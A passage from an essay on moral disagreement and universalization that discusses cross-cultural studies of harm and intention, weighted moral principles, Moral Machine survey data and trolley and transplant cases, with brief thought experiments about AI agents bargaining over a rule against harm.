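The changes range from a quarter to nearly two thirds of a point, and every average is still well on the bad side of neutral. So distance does soften moral judgment, as Fessler and colleagues say, but Piazza and Sousa are right that most people still think the act wrong. That continued disapproval matters more for whether people share a rule against harm. The softening matters for enforcement, because people who mind a wrong less will probably do less to stop it.

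These stories don't quite test whether the rule protects outsiders. When the interviewer set a theft in another society, both the thief and the victim belonged to that society. A participant could condemn that theft less because they saw it as a matter for the other society to deal with. A harder test would be a story in which one of the participant's own neighbours robs a foreigner.

### Accidents, excuses and revenge

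People who agree that hurting others is wrong can still disagree about when someone who causes harm deserves blame. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Participants heard stories in which, for example, a man took another person's bag either on purpose or because he mistook it for his own. Other stories involved hitting someone, poisoning a well and eating a forbidden food.

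Overall, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The effect varied widely by act and by society. Intent multiplied those odds by 20 for theft, by 7 for poisoning the well, and by only 1.5 for eating the forbidden food. It mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and made no significant overall difference among the Yasawans or the Himba, a people of southern Africa. Anthropologists have reported that people on Yasawa discourage speculation about what others are thinking.

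Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, warn against concluding that some cultures simply ignore intentions. In one archive, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant records punished at least some harms, usually killings, equally whether or not they were accidental. But these rules generally cover only a few kinds of case. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest makes crops fail and children die, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people accept an apology and compensation from somebody who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, while somebody who breaks it on purpose faces the village assembly and has to pay punitive damages.

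All ten societies in the 2016 study accepted some excuses for hitting another person. They judged a man less harshly if he struck someone who was attacking him with a knife, or someone who was blocking his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. This helps Hutchins's case, because most agents would find it hard to accept a code that forbade self-defence.

People disagree much more about revenge. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies in their sample felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others gave priority to keeping the peace within the group. Barrett and Saxe report that 45 of 71 societies had some form of collective guilt, in which a whole family may have to answer for what one member did. Where that includes blood revenge, a man who kills the cousin of his brother's murderer may think he has done his duty, while someone who believes only in individual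 guilt will think he has murdered an innocent person. Both can sincerely say that they are against killing without a good reason.

### What counts as harm

Most of the acts in these interviews were harmful by anyone's standards. Agents with different objectives will also face cases where they disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

Whether an act made somebody worse off depends on what we compare their situation with. Jonathan Winterbottom, in a dissertation on reparations for historical injustice, defends a *counterfactual* comparison, in which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This works well for a stolen bag. But suppose the trader poisons the river on Monday, and a rival firm would have done so that same day if the trader hadn't. The conservationist is no worse off than it would otherwise have been, so on a simple version of this account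 the trader did it no harm.

Comparing the victim's situation before and after the act would give the right answer about the river, but the wrong one about a doctor who slows a fatal disease but cannot stop it, because the patient gets worse throughout the treatment. We could instead ask whether the victim has less than they had a right to. But then the agents would need to agree about rights before they could agree about harm, and Hutchins hopes to derive rights from the agreement.

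The choice of comparison also affects Harman's bargain. Suppose the trader has let some villagers use its well for years, and one morning it locks the gate. It has harmed them compared with the day before, but has merely stopped helping them compared with a world in which it never existed. If the code forbids harm strictly and asks for only a little help, the trader will prefer the second comparison and the villagers will prefer the first.

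Consent settles some disputes about harm. A surgeon who cuts open a willing patient does not wrong them, even if the operation fails. It is less clear that consent settles the matter when a customer agrees to buy an addictive product only because the seller created the craving for it. Similarly, a worker may accept a job that will ruin his lungs because his family would otherwise go hungry, and people disagree about whether his employer is harming him or giving him the best chance he has.

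A rule against harm also has to deal with risk. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, though most never hit one, so a ban on all risk would end driving. If the rule banned only actual injury, the trader could bury a barrel of poison with a one in ten chance of leaking and would have done nothing wrong unless it leaked. Agents could set a limit somewhere in between, but a timid agent and a bold one would disagree about where, as would the agent that profits from the barrel and the one that lives next to it.

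Lichtenberg uses the term "new harms" for harms that many people do together through ordinary activities, such as burning fuel or buying certain goods. Nobody's share would matter much alone, but the risks and small effects add up. If these count as harm, the duty not to harm may demand as many sacrifices as a duty to help strangers would. The rich would then have the same reason to resist the duty not to harm that Harman gave for resisting the duty to help. Everyone may accept the ban on harm partly because they still think of harm as something like a punch.

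It is also unclear whether offending people harms them. Bloom points out that people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and that every society cares about some kinds of sexual behaviour. Some psychologists think that people who condemn a private sexual act believe it does some harm, perhaps to the person doing it. Bloom thinks much of this condemnation comes from disgust that evolved for other purposes.

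If offence counts as harm, a majority can forbid whatever upsets it, and the code will leave agents little freedom to pursue their own objectives. But if offence never counts, a woman whose neighbour mutilates her father's corpse has no complaint under the rule. Similarly, the conservationist is distressed when a beetle species dies out on an island it has never visited, and may consider this a worse injury than any theft of its equipment. The trader will say that nobody touched the conservationist or anything it owned.

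### Whom the rule protects

Even a precise definition of harm would not settle who is entitled to protection. Psychologists use the term *scope of justice* for the set of people to whom someone thinks fairness applies. In-Mind's *Justice seems not to be for all* reports that people tend either not to apply their concerns about fairness to those outside this scope or to see those concerns as irrelevant. This helps explain how a slave owner could condemn cruelty and see no conflict with how he lived. Telling him that harm is wrong would not have changed his mind about slavery, because he already agreed that it was wrong to harm the people within his scope of justice.

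Many moral theories give animals some protection, but few protect them as much as people. *Outline of the Dual Value Theory* holds that moral agents have duties not to harm any sentient being. If the being has moral status but no rights, they may trade off its well-being against that of others. If it has rights, they need a stronger justification for harming it than a greater benefit to others. Suppose mice have no rights. An experiment that hurt a hundred mice might then be acceptable if it cured enough people, but the same experiment on one unwilling human would not be. A code can therefore protect everyone but some much less than others, and agents that all accept a rule against harm may differ greatly in how strong they take that rule to be.

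AI systems might need protection for two separate reasons, which *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad) mentions but sets aside. First, the systems might have welfare of their own, which efforts to give them human values could fail to respect. Second, giving them some control over their values might make them more cooperative, even if they have no moral status. Concern for welfare would protect a system that can suffer even if it has no bargaining power. A group that relied on bargaining alone could ignore that system and protect a powerful one that feels nothing, because bargaining gives the most protection to agents that can already look after themselves.

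### Agents that are hard to hurt

Hart based rules against violence on human vulnerability, but an invulnerable agent could also want such rules if others could damage the things it cares about. Even if nobody could damage the conservationist itself, it would still want others not to burn down its forest, and might agree to leave the trader's factories alone in return. The ban on harm would then protect forests and factories instead of bodies. An agent would have no selfish reason to bargain only if others could damage neither it nor what it cares about. For example, an agent that wants nothing except to calculate more digits of pi, on computers that nobody else can reach, might leave everyone alone for centuries but stop doing so when it wanted more computers.

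Copying raises different problems. An AI system might run as a thousand copies and back up each one every night. If somebody deleted a copy at noon, the system would lose half a day of that copy's work, and might consider this theft rather than killing. Destroying all the backups, or altering the system's objectives in a way that spread to every copy, would be a much greater threat to it. The system might also object to an injury that no human has ever suffered, which is having a copy stolen and put to work for a rival.

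Such a system would also be hard to punish. Prison frightens people because each of them has only one life. A system with a thousand copies could send one to break the rules and accept its loss. To deter the system, other agents might have to penalise every copy for what one did. Many human societies have punished whole families for one member's crime, which people who believe in individual guilt find unjust. Punishing every copy seems less unjust, because the copies share an objective and may have planned the crime together, but a copy that started with the same code and has since diverged from the others could reasonably object.

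A rule that protects everyone must also specify how to count copies. If it protects each running copy as fully as a person, the system can fill the trader's computers with copies of itself that the trader may not delete. If it protects the system only as a whole, anybody may delete 999 of its 1,000 copies, even if those copies have come to want different things. An agent that can copy itself will tend to prefer the first rule, while an agent that owns computers and cannot copy itself will tend to prefer the second.

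## Why agreement on principles leaves cases in dispute

Nearly everyone accepts the rule "do not kill", at least in the sense that killing a person needs a very good reason. Yet people who accept it reach opposite verdicts on euthanasia, war and abortion. Some of them have the facts wrong or reason badly, but others seem to make neither mistake.

Rawls's burdens of judgment are the classic list of causes for such disagreement. In *Political Liberalism* he gives six:

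1. The evidence is complex, or points in different directions.
2. People who agree about which considerations matter may still give them different weights.
3. Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
4. People's experience of life affects how they assess evidence and weigh values, and no two people have had the same experience.
5. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on each side, which are hard to compare.
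6. No society can make room for every value, so people have to choose between values they cherish.

Rawls left out prejudice and self-interest because he wanted to explain disagreement among people who reason in good faith. But interests also affect actual disputes, so the table includes them. It lists questions that can divide people who all accept "do not kill".

| | Euthanasia | War | Abortion |
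|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Would legal euthanasia put pressure on patients who want to live? | Would an invasion stop a massacre or prolong the fighting? | How many abortions would a ban prevent? |
| **Meaning** | Is switching off a ventilator killing? | Is starving a city by blockade killing? | Is it killing to remove an embryo that cannot survive? |
| **Who is covered** | Can a patient give up the rule's protection? | Does the rule protect enemy soldiers? | Does the rule protect a foetus, and from what age? |
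| **Weight** | How much suffering outweighs the rule? | How many lives must a war save? | How much does a woman's control of her body count? |
| **Interests** | Who inherits, and who pays for care? | Who gains land or power? | Who would have to carry the pregnancy? |

### What information and reasoning can settle

More information could answer many of the factual questions. Several countries have legalised euthanasia, for example, so researchers can study whether patients there come under pressure to die. It is much harder to find out what would have happened if a country had not gone to war. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that factual disputes about the distant past or the far future may be impossible to resolve in practice. People also disagree about which sources to trust, and a new study will do little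 to persuade those who distrust the researchers. Some claims only look factual. Two people could agree on every effect of the Covid-19 lockdowns and still disagree about whether they were an overreaction, because one cares more about freedom and the other about public health.

Information does much less to settle what a word means. Two doctors can know exactly what will happen when they switch off a ventilator and still disagree about whether to call it killing. They might make progress by asking what makes killing wrong. If it is wrong because it takes away a life that the victim wants, the label matters little when the patient has asked to die. But they may disagree about what makes it wrong, and the concept of killing may remain vague however well they reason. Agents who need a common rule can sometimes agree on a definition. The law in many countries treats people as dead once their brains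 have permanently stopped working, even if a machine keeps their hearts beating. Doctors can follow this definition without agreeing on what death ultimately is.

Who is covered depends partly on facts. Somebody who thinks a foetus gains protection when it can feel pain needs biology to say when that happens, while somebody who thinks every living human organism is protected does not. Better reasoning can expose inconsistency, for instance if the test a person uses to exclude a foetus would also exclude a newborn baby. In the ethics of war, Michael Walzer argued that soldiers on both sides may kill one another because all of them are dangerous. Jeff McMahan replied that people who defend themselves against an unjust attack do not lose their protection, just as a guard who draws a gun on a bank robber does not give the robber a right to shoot. The comparison has persuaded many philosophers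 but not all, and both sides already knew the facts.

Interests cause disagreement in two ways. A minister who would gain from a war may honestly overestimate the threat, and better reasoning could correct that. But the minister may also see the threat accurately and want the war anyway. Information and argument may not change that, in which case other people would have to offer something in return for peace or make war less attractive.

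### Two doctors with different weights

Suppose two doctors, Nadia and Tom, both accept that they should not kill and that they should give suffering patients the relief they ask for. They also agree on how strongly each principle applies to any case, on a scale from 0 to 10. They disagree only about how much weight each principle should get. Nadia gives "do not kill" a weight of 0.6 and relief 0.4, while Tom gives "do not kill" 0.4 and relief 0.6. Each doctor multiplies the scores by the weights and allows an act if relief has the higher total. The last two columns of the table list the total for "do not kill" first.

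| Act | Do not kill | Relief | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a patient who wants to live, to free a bed | 10 | 0 | Forbids (6.0, 0) | Forbids (4.0, 0) |
| Lethal injection for a healthy man after a divorce | 9 | 4 | Forbids (5.4, 1.6) | Forbids (3.6, 2.4) |
| Lethal injection for a patient in severe pain with years to live | 7 | 6 | **Forbids** (4.2, 2.4) | **Allows** (2.8, 3.6) |
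| Lethal injection for a patient in severe pain with days to live | 5 | 7 | **Forbids** (3.0, 2.8) | **Allows** (2.0, 4.2) |
| Switching off a ventilator at the patient's request | 3 | 8 | Allows (1.8, 3.2) | Allows (1.2, 4.8) |
| Painkillers that may shorten life by hours | 2 | 9 | Allows (1.2, 3.6) | Allows (0.8, 5.4) |

The agents agree on four cases and disagree on the two with the closest scores. In general, they disagree only when the score for relief is between two thirds and one and a half times the score for "do not kill". If both scores were spread evenly over the scale and independent of each other, the agents would disagree in a third of all cases. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, they would disagree in about 18%.

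Anyone who heard Nadia and Tom argue would probably think they disagree more than they do. They agree that killing a patient to free a bed is wrong, so they have no reason to discuss it and spend their time on the close cases. Public debate presumably makes disagreement look larger than it is for the same reason.

New information can settle some of these disputes without changing the weights. In the case of the patient with days to live, if the doctors learned that the pain was worse than they had thought and raised the score for relief from 7 to 8, Nadia would allow the injection by 3.2 to 3.0. If a new drug controlled most of the pain and the score fell to 3, Tom would forbid it by 2.0 to 1.8. Either discovery would make them agree on this case, but they would still disagree about the next close one.

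### Evidence that people differ over weights

Real people don't state their weights, so researchers have to infer them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether opponents at least recognise the same arguments. The researchers gave 568 Americans a selection from 98 moral questions, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. Participants answered yes or no and ticked which kinds of argument, such as harm, fairness, liberty or authority, supported their answer. They then ticked the kinds they expected someone on the other side to choose.

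Liberals and conservatives agreed almost perfectly about which arguments go with which opinions. They scored 0.93 on a measure where 1 means complete agreement, and random variation in the samples would have limited even identical groups to about 0.94. People for and against a given opinion also agreed closely in the United States (0.82, where identical groups would have scored about 0.85) and fairly closely in Britain. In Israel and Brazil, the scores were further below those expected of identical groups (0.57 against 0.69 in Israel, and 0.53 against 0.72 in Brazil).

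Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people disagree about which justifications matter most, rather than about which ones apply. That fits Nadia and Tom, but the experiment does not quite establish it, because an atheist can know that opponents of euthanasia appeal to God's will and still give that argument no weight. Someone who gives a principle no weight has rejected it, which is a deeper disagreement than giving it a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6.

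*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured choices directly and on a much larger scale. In an online game, players chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differed in nine respects, including their number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

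Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Among the roughly 493,000 players who gave demographic details, grouping by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

The preferences varied in strength between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contained countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contained Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Eastern players had a much weaker preference for the young. Southern players had a weaker preference for humans over pets and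 a stronger preference for women and for physically fit characters.

Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, not that Japanese players didn't care how many people died.

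The players chose to take part and were not representative of their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. National averages also can't show how strongly individuals hold a preference. A country's preference for the young might be weak because most players there care a little about age, or because half of them care a lot and the rest not at all. Still, a separate study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and found the same overall pattern of preferences in every country, though its strength varied considerably.

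Experts don't always accept what the public prefers. In 2017 a German government commission ruled that self-driving cars must not use age to choose between people. Members of the commission and players of the Moral Machine game could all accept that every life matters and still disagree about whether a child's death is worse than an old man's.

### Where philosophers agree

Professional philosophers agree more about some moral cases than about moral theories. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 of them, about 32% favoured deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good), 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would do. Some chose more than one. But 75% of those who answered the question thought capital punishment impermissible, against 18% who thought it permissible, and 82% thought abortion in the first three months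 permissible, against 13% who did not. They were more evenly divided about eating meat, which 48% thought acceptable and 45% did not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent research has found clear majorities in several debates that philosophers often treat as evenly balanced. In a later survey of 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists, 91% of those who took a side thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. The figure fell to 82.5% for the middle three months and 51% for the last three. We would expect this pattern if people accept similar considerations but weigh them differently. As the foetus becomes more like a newborn baby, nearly everyone gives its claims more weight, but people differ on when those claims outweigh the woman's.

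These majorities may partly reflect who becomes a philosopher. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in the later survey, and only 11% of the conservatives who took a side wanted abortion to be legal even in the first three months. The training that philosophers share cannot have been enough to make them agree. But in a smaller follow-up with 48 American ethicists, all the respondents condemned slavery and killing people for their religious beliefs. Philosophers with incompatible theories can evidently agree on a great deal, including many cases that divide the public.

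### Whether better reasoning would end the disagreement

Nadia and Tom's disagreement is radical if they would still use different weights with all the relevant facts, nothing to gain and perfect reasoning. Doris, Plakias and Stich think the disagreement over the South's culture of honour is probably radical.

Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes two studies by Nisbett and Cohen. In the first, they asked white northerners and southerners about violence. The southerners were more likely to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified", and to disapprove of a man who did not respond with violence. In the second, they tested how employers responded to an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's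 fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while northern employers treated them alike.

Doris and his colleagues argue that neither northerners nor southerners seem irrational. The two groups apparently agree about what counts as an insult, and no difference in religious belief seems to explain the result. It is also not obvious how southerners would profit from being "quick on the draw".

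Their second example concerns a town where people will riot, and many will die, unless the authorities punish somebody for a murder. The authorities cannot find the murderer, so they frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for what happened to him. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, so they don't seem to have disagreed about those facts.

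Both results may be compatible with agreement on principles. Some critics think the southern employers may have been readier to forgive the killing without thinking it permissible. Fitzpatrick notes that the Chinese students seem to have cared about the innocent man too, since they blamed the townspeople for his punishment. Perhaps both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently. Their disagreement would then be more like Nadia and Tom's than a clash of principles.

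In his main reply, Fitzpatrick grants that the groups disagree but questions whether either has reasoned about it. He takes his account of moral psychology from Stich himself and the philosopher Chandra Sripada. In their model, children absorb the norms of their group without noticing, and those norms later produce quick, emotional judgments. People can also reason consciously about morality, but they seldom do. So the northerners, southerners and students were probably reporting judgments they had absorbed and never examined.

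Many realists think people discover moral truths by *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Rawls made famous. A person starts with moral judgments they have absorbed that seem reliable, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises either when they conflict. The results must also fit the person's other beliefs, including scientific ones. If people disagree before going through this process, we don't know whether they would still disagree afterwards.

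In *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, a lecture abstract, Stich says he thinks moral disagreements would probably persist, because people who start with different norms will tend to end with different ones. He allows plenty of room for reasoning but denies that his model supports the idea that reasoning will bring people to agree. For example, a southerner might make his beliefs about honour perfectly consistent and keep nearly all of them.

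Fitzpatrick answers that reflective equilibrium demands much more than consistency. Beliefs also have to support and explain one another, and few traditional moralities would meet that requirement without heavy revision. Scientific knowledge may rule some of them out. Some philosophers would also require people to seek out experiences that might change their minds, such as getting to know people who disagree with them. But Fitzpatrick doesn't claim that these demands would produce agreement, because nobody has said precisely enough how the method works, including whether a moral belief always has to give way when it conflicts with a non-moral one.

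Fitzpatrick is right that the surveys did not test what people would think after careful reflection. But this defence makes it hard to see what evidence could count against realism, since nobody has completed that reflection. It also weakens the realists' own evidence, as Fitzpatrick admits, because people may have absorbed the views they share as unreflectively as the views they dispute.

### What counts as reasoning well

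To know whether a disagreement is radical, we would need a list of the failures that good reasoners avoid. Everyone would include ignorance of the facts and plain contradictions, but people dispute what else belongs on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emotion. Many philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgment, but others think it can help people notice what matters. Suppose Tom supports euthanasia because he has watched patients die in agony. Nadia might say that the experience has biased him, and he might say that she lacks the experience needed to judge.

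The standard for ideal reasoning can also determine the answer in advance. If it requires only consistency and a few facts, people with different values can obviously meet it and still disagree. If it requires everyone to give cruelty the correct weight, anyone who disagrees about cruelty fails by definition. If it requires knowing everything, no human will ever meet it. A useful standard would have to exclude real mistakes without assuming which moral view is correct.

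### Cases with no right answer

Nadia and Tom may be unable to agree because their question has no correct answer. Some realists accept that this is true of certain moral questions, because the concepts involved are vague or because two values cannot be measured against each other. There may be no exact day on which a foetus becomes a person, just as there is no exact number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. Perhaps any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 for "do not kill" is acceptable. Killing a patient to free a bed would then be wrong on every acceptable weighting, while the injection for the patient with days to live would be neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. Realists could therefore explain why disagreement about the injection persists and still hold that there are moral truths.

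The philosopher Don Loeb and others have objected that experts ought to notice when a question has no answer and stop holding confident opinions about it. If the moral questions about early abortion and capital punishment have no answer, a great many experts have failed to notice. In the 2020 survey, only about 5% of the philosophers who answered the question about early abortion, and 7% of those who answered the one about capital punishment, declined to call the practice permissible or impermissible. Competent people also don't always argue most about the questions that look vaguest.

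That is a good reason not to explain every famous dispute this way. But vagueness can be hard to recognise in one's own moral views. Nadia's weights feel right to her, but she can't tell from experience whether other weights would also be acceptable. Philosophers also abstain more on some questions than on others. In the same survey, 23% took neither side on whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. They no doubt had different reasons for abstaining, so this is only weak evidence that they had recognised a question without an answer.

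Some philosophers think that experts should suspend judgment when equally capable people disagree with them, even if there is a right answer. This principle is open to Sampson's objection that arguments from disagreement undermine themselves, and David Christensen, who defends the principle, accepts that nobody should currently be confident in it. Sampson thinks we should probably suspend judgment on some moral questions because the evidence is inconclusive, not because philosophers disagree.

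Doctors can suspend judgment about euthanasia, but a hospital still has to decide whether to offer it. If it let each doctor choose whether to take part, Nadia wouldn't have to give an injection she thinks is wrong, but she might still object to working where Tom gives them. Lyreskog and colleagues observe that the most bitter moral disputes tend to arise where people need a common policy and no policy respects every view. Even having no policy amounts to permitting or forbidding the practice. A vote may settle the hospital's policy without changing either doctor's beliefs.

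## Testing a rule by imagining that everyone followed it

Before the hospital votes on euthanasia, Nadia and Tom could each ask what would happen if every doctor felt free to give a lethal injection to any patient who requested one. Hutchins expects agents to test moral rules this way, which is called universalization. An agent can do this without negotiating, but it has to predict what would happen in a hypothetical world.

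### From "bad for me" to "wrong"

Hutchins describes three steps. If somebody steals the trader's steel, the trader first judges the theft bad because of its own loss. It then generalises this to a simple rule that it could easily explain to others, such as "theft is bad". So far it has considered only its own interests. Finally, it asks what would happen if everyone were allowed to steal. Stealing is wrong if this would generally hinder other agents in pursuing their objectives, good if it would generally help them, and neutral if it would do neither. To test a duty, such as paying taxes, the agent asks what would happen if everyone had to do it.

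The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, but his test was different. He asked whether an agent could will its maxim as a law for everyone. In his best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could no longer borrow money that way. He therefore cannot will that everyone adopt his policy and still expect it to work. Kant also rejected some policies that everyone could follow, such as never helping others, because he thought no rational person could will them for everyone. On Hutchins's test, false promises are wrong for a different reason, which is that lenders would lose money and honest borrowers would find it harder to get a loan.

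Hutchins calls a code that permits killing "logically inconsistent", which sounds like Kant's objection. But everyone could have permission to kill without contradiction. Most agents would get less done because they would devote so much effort to defending themselves, but a paperclip maker strong enough to survive might get more done. It could follow all three steps correctly, see that a general permission to kill would hinder the others, and not care. Hutchins answers on practical grounds that others will more readily accept a rule that benefits them too, but this matters to the paperclip maker only while it needs their agreement.

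Agents with different objectives may also disagree about the result of this test. If everyone could fell trees, the trader would gain and the conservationist would lose. To say whether felling trees "generally" helps or hinders, they would have to compare those gains and losses, and the same kind of comparison made it hard to choose a code for their river.

### Four ways to save five people

Hutchins applies the test to four cases in which somebody saves five people instead of one. A firefighter who has time to clear only one doorway rescues five people from one room and leaves one person in another. An engineer pulls a lever to divert a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. A bystander pushes a fat man off a bridge to stop a train that would have killed five. A doctor kills a healthy patient and gives her organs to five dying patients.

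Hutchins thinks the firefighter and the engineer act rightly and the bystander and the doctor act wrongly, and most people surveyed agree. The firefighter is risking his own life, and would have done well to save anyone. The engineer has to choose, and an innocent person will die whatever she does. Only the objections to the other two acts involve universalization. In any other situation we would call the bystander's push murder, and if anybody could commit murder whenever they thought it would improve the world, there would be chaos. If doctors could kill healthy patients, people would be too frightened to seek treatment.

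But the engineer's excuse also applies to the bystander, since innocent people will die whether or not he pushes. And the objection to the bystander also applies to the engineer, who kills a man because she thinks the world will be better for it. Hutchins reaches different verdicts on the two by describing their acts differently before applying the test, and both descriptions in each row of the table are true.

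| Act | Description likely to fail the test | Description that might pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Firefighter** | Leaving a trapped person to die | Saving the larger group when there is no time to save both |
| **Lever** | Killing someone to make the world better | Turning a runaway train towards fewer people |
| **Footbridge** | Killing someone to make the world better | Pushing someone in front of a train when nothing else will save five others |
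| **Transplant** | Killing someone to make the world better | Killing a healthy patient whose organs will save five others |

Emergencies like the one on the bridge are extremely rare. Suppose a country has one every ten years. If everyone were free to push in just those circumstances, the permission would save four lives a decade. It would do more harm than good only if it also led to more than four deaths a decade, perhaps because some bystanders misjudged the situation and killed a man without stopping the train. That may well happen, but it is far from chaos. Calling the push murder avoids this calculation by assuming that the push is wrong.

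### Which description counts

Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She thought Kant was so strict about lying that he never considered describing a lie as anything but a lie. Someone who lies to hide a friend from a murderer could describe the act as lying to save a life, which everyone might well be free to do. Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who thought we should follow a principle justified by its usefulness when only one such principle applies to an act. She argued that we can describe almost any act so that several such principles apply. The push, for instance, breaks the principle of not killing but follows the principle of saving as many people as possible.

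An agent could cheat by making the description absurdly narrow, such as "anyone named John may do this on 17 July". A ban on names and dates would exclude that. Gert's restriction to morally relevant features would exclude more, but it would still allow the narrow description of the push, because the number of people an act saves is morally relevant on almost any view.

If the description of an action includes every detail that affects the outcome, asking what would happen if everyone did it in those exact circumstances is not very different from asking what will happen this time. If the description leaves out too much, the test will condemn self-defence along with murder. To find a useful description between these extremes, an agent must already have some idea of which differences matter morally. Agents who disagree about that can apply the test correctly and still reach different rules.

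### The transplant rule in numbers

Hutchins's main argument against the transplant is that people would fear doctors, so it matters how much harm that fear would do. Suppose that each year 6 people in every 100,000 form a group like the one in the story, with five dying patients and one healthy person whose organs would save them. Five of them die without a transplant rule and only one dies with it, so the rule saves four lives per 100,000 people a year, before we count its side effects.

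Suppose that another 400 people in every 100,000 fall ill each year with something that will kill them unless they go to hospital. The table shows what happens if fear keeps some of them away.

| Share who stay away | Extra deaths | Overall effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 2 lives saved |
| 1% | 4 | None |
| 5% | 20 | 16 lives lost |

Nobody can tell whether the share would be 0.5% or 5% just by imagining that everyone followed the rule, so two agents with the same values could make reasonable guesses and reach opposite verdicts.

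Actual figures suggest a smaller benefit. In Germany, 743 people on the transplant waiting list died in 2022, according to *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*, a plan for a hospital trial. That is about 0.9 per 100,000 inhabitants. If doctors could have saved them all by killing one person for every five saved, the rule would have saved a net 0.7 lives or so per 100,000. With a benefit that small, the rule would fail if even one in 500 seriously ill people stayed away.

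People do die because of mistrust of doctors. *They don't care to study it*, a study of cancer patients and their carers, links abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, to less contact with health care and higher death rates. But it is much harder to estimate how many deaths result from a particular cause of mistrust. In 2012, Germans learned that some doctors had falsified patients' data to move them up the transplant waiting list. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,046 that year to 876 in 2013, according to *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany*. Many people blamed the scandal. But *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* points out that public support for donation stayed high and that the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade. Hospitals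 may instead have failed to identify potential donors. Since researchers cannot agree on how this scandal affected donation, guesses about the effects of an imaginary scandal deserve little confidence.

A different transplant rule might also frighten people less. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris accepted that letting doctors seize passers-by would cause terror. He imagined a scheme in which everyone has a number and a computer picks a donor at random whenever one death would save two or more patients. With the invented figures above, the lottery would kill one person in 100,000 a year, whereas five in 100,000 now die for lack of an organ. Harris suggested that the risk might be lower than the risk of dying on the roads, which few people worry about much. Since the computer would draw from the whole population, people would gain little by avoiding hospitals.

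Peter Singer, a utilitarian who shared Harris's doubts about the usual objections to killing, argued in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977) that Harris had underestimated how much less care people would take of their health if they could count on a new heart. Careful people would gain nothing from their care, and might even be more likely to die, because the computer would select people with healthy organs. Harris had proposed excluding patients who had brought their illness on themselves, but Singer thought this exclusion would be impossible to apply once one considered sugar, eggs, stressful jobs and careless driving.

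How much this matters again depends on the numbers. If the lottery kills one person for every five it saves, the need for organs would have to grow more than fivefold before the lottery killed more people than now die waiting. But careless living also causes deaths that no transplant can prevent, and four more such deaths per 100,000 would cancel the benefit. Harris thought hard about his scheme but still missed how far this problem reached.

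### When people ask "What if everyone did that?"

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way. They used *threshold problems*, in which an act does no harm if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. It is safe if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

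In the first version, the others don't want more fish. In the second, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry that the fish will run out. John does no harm in either version, yet 76% of participants found his act acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second. Participants may have been following the other people's disapproval, so Levine and colleagues ran another experiment in which the others always objected to the hook and only the danger to the fish varied. In that experiment, 51% accepted John's act when the fish could run out, and 93% accepted it when they couldn't.

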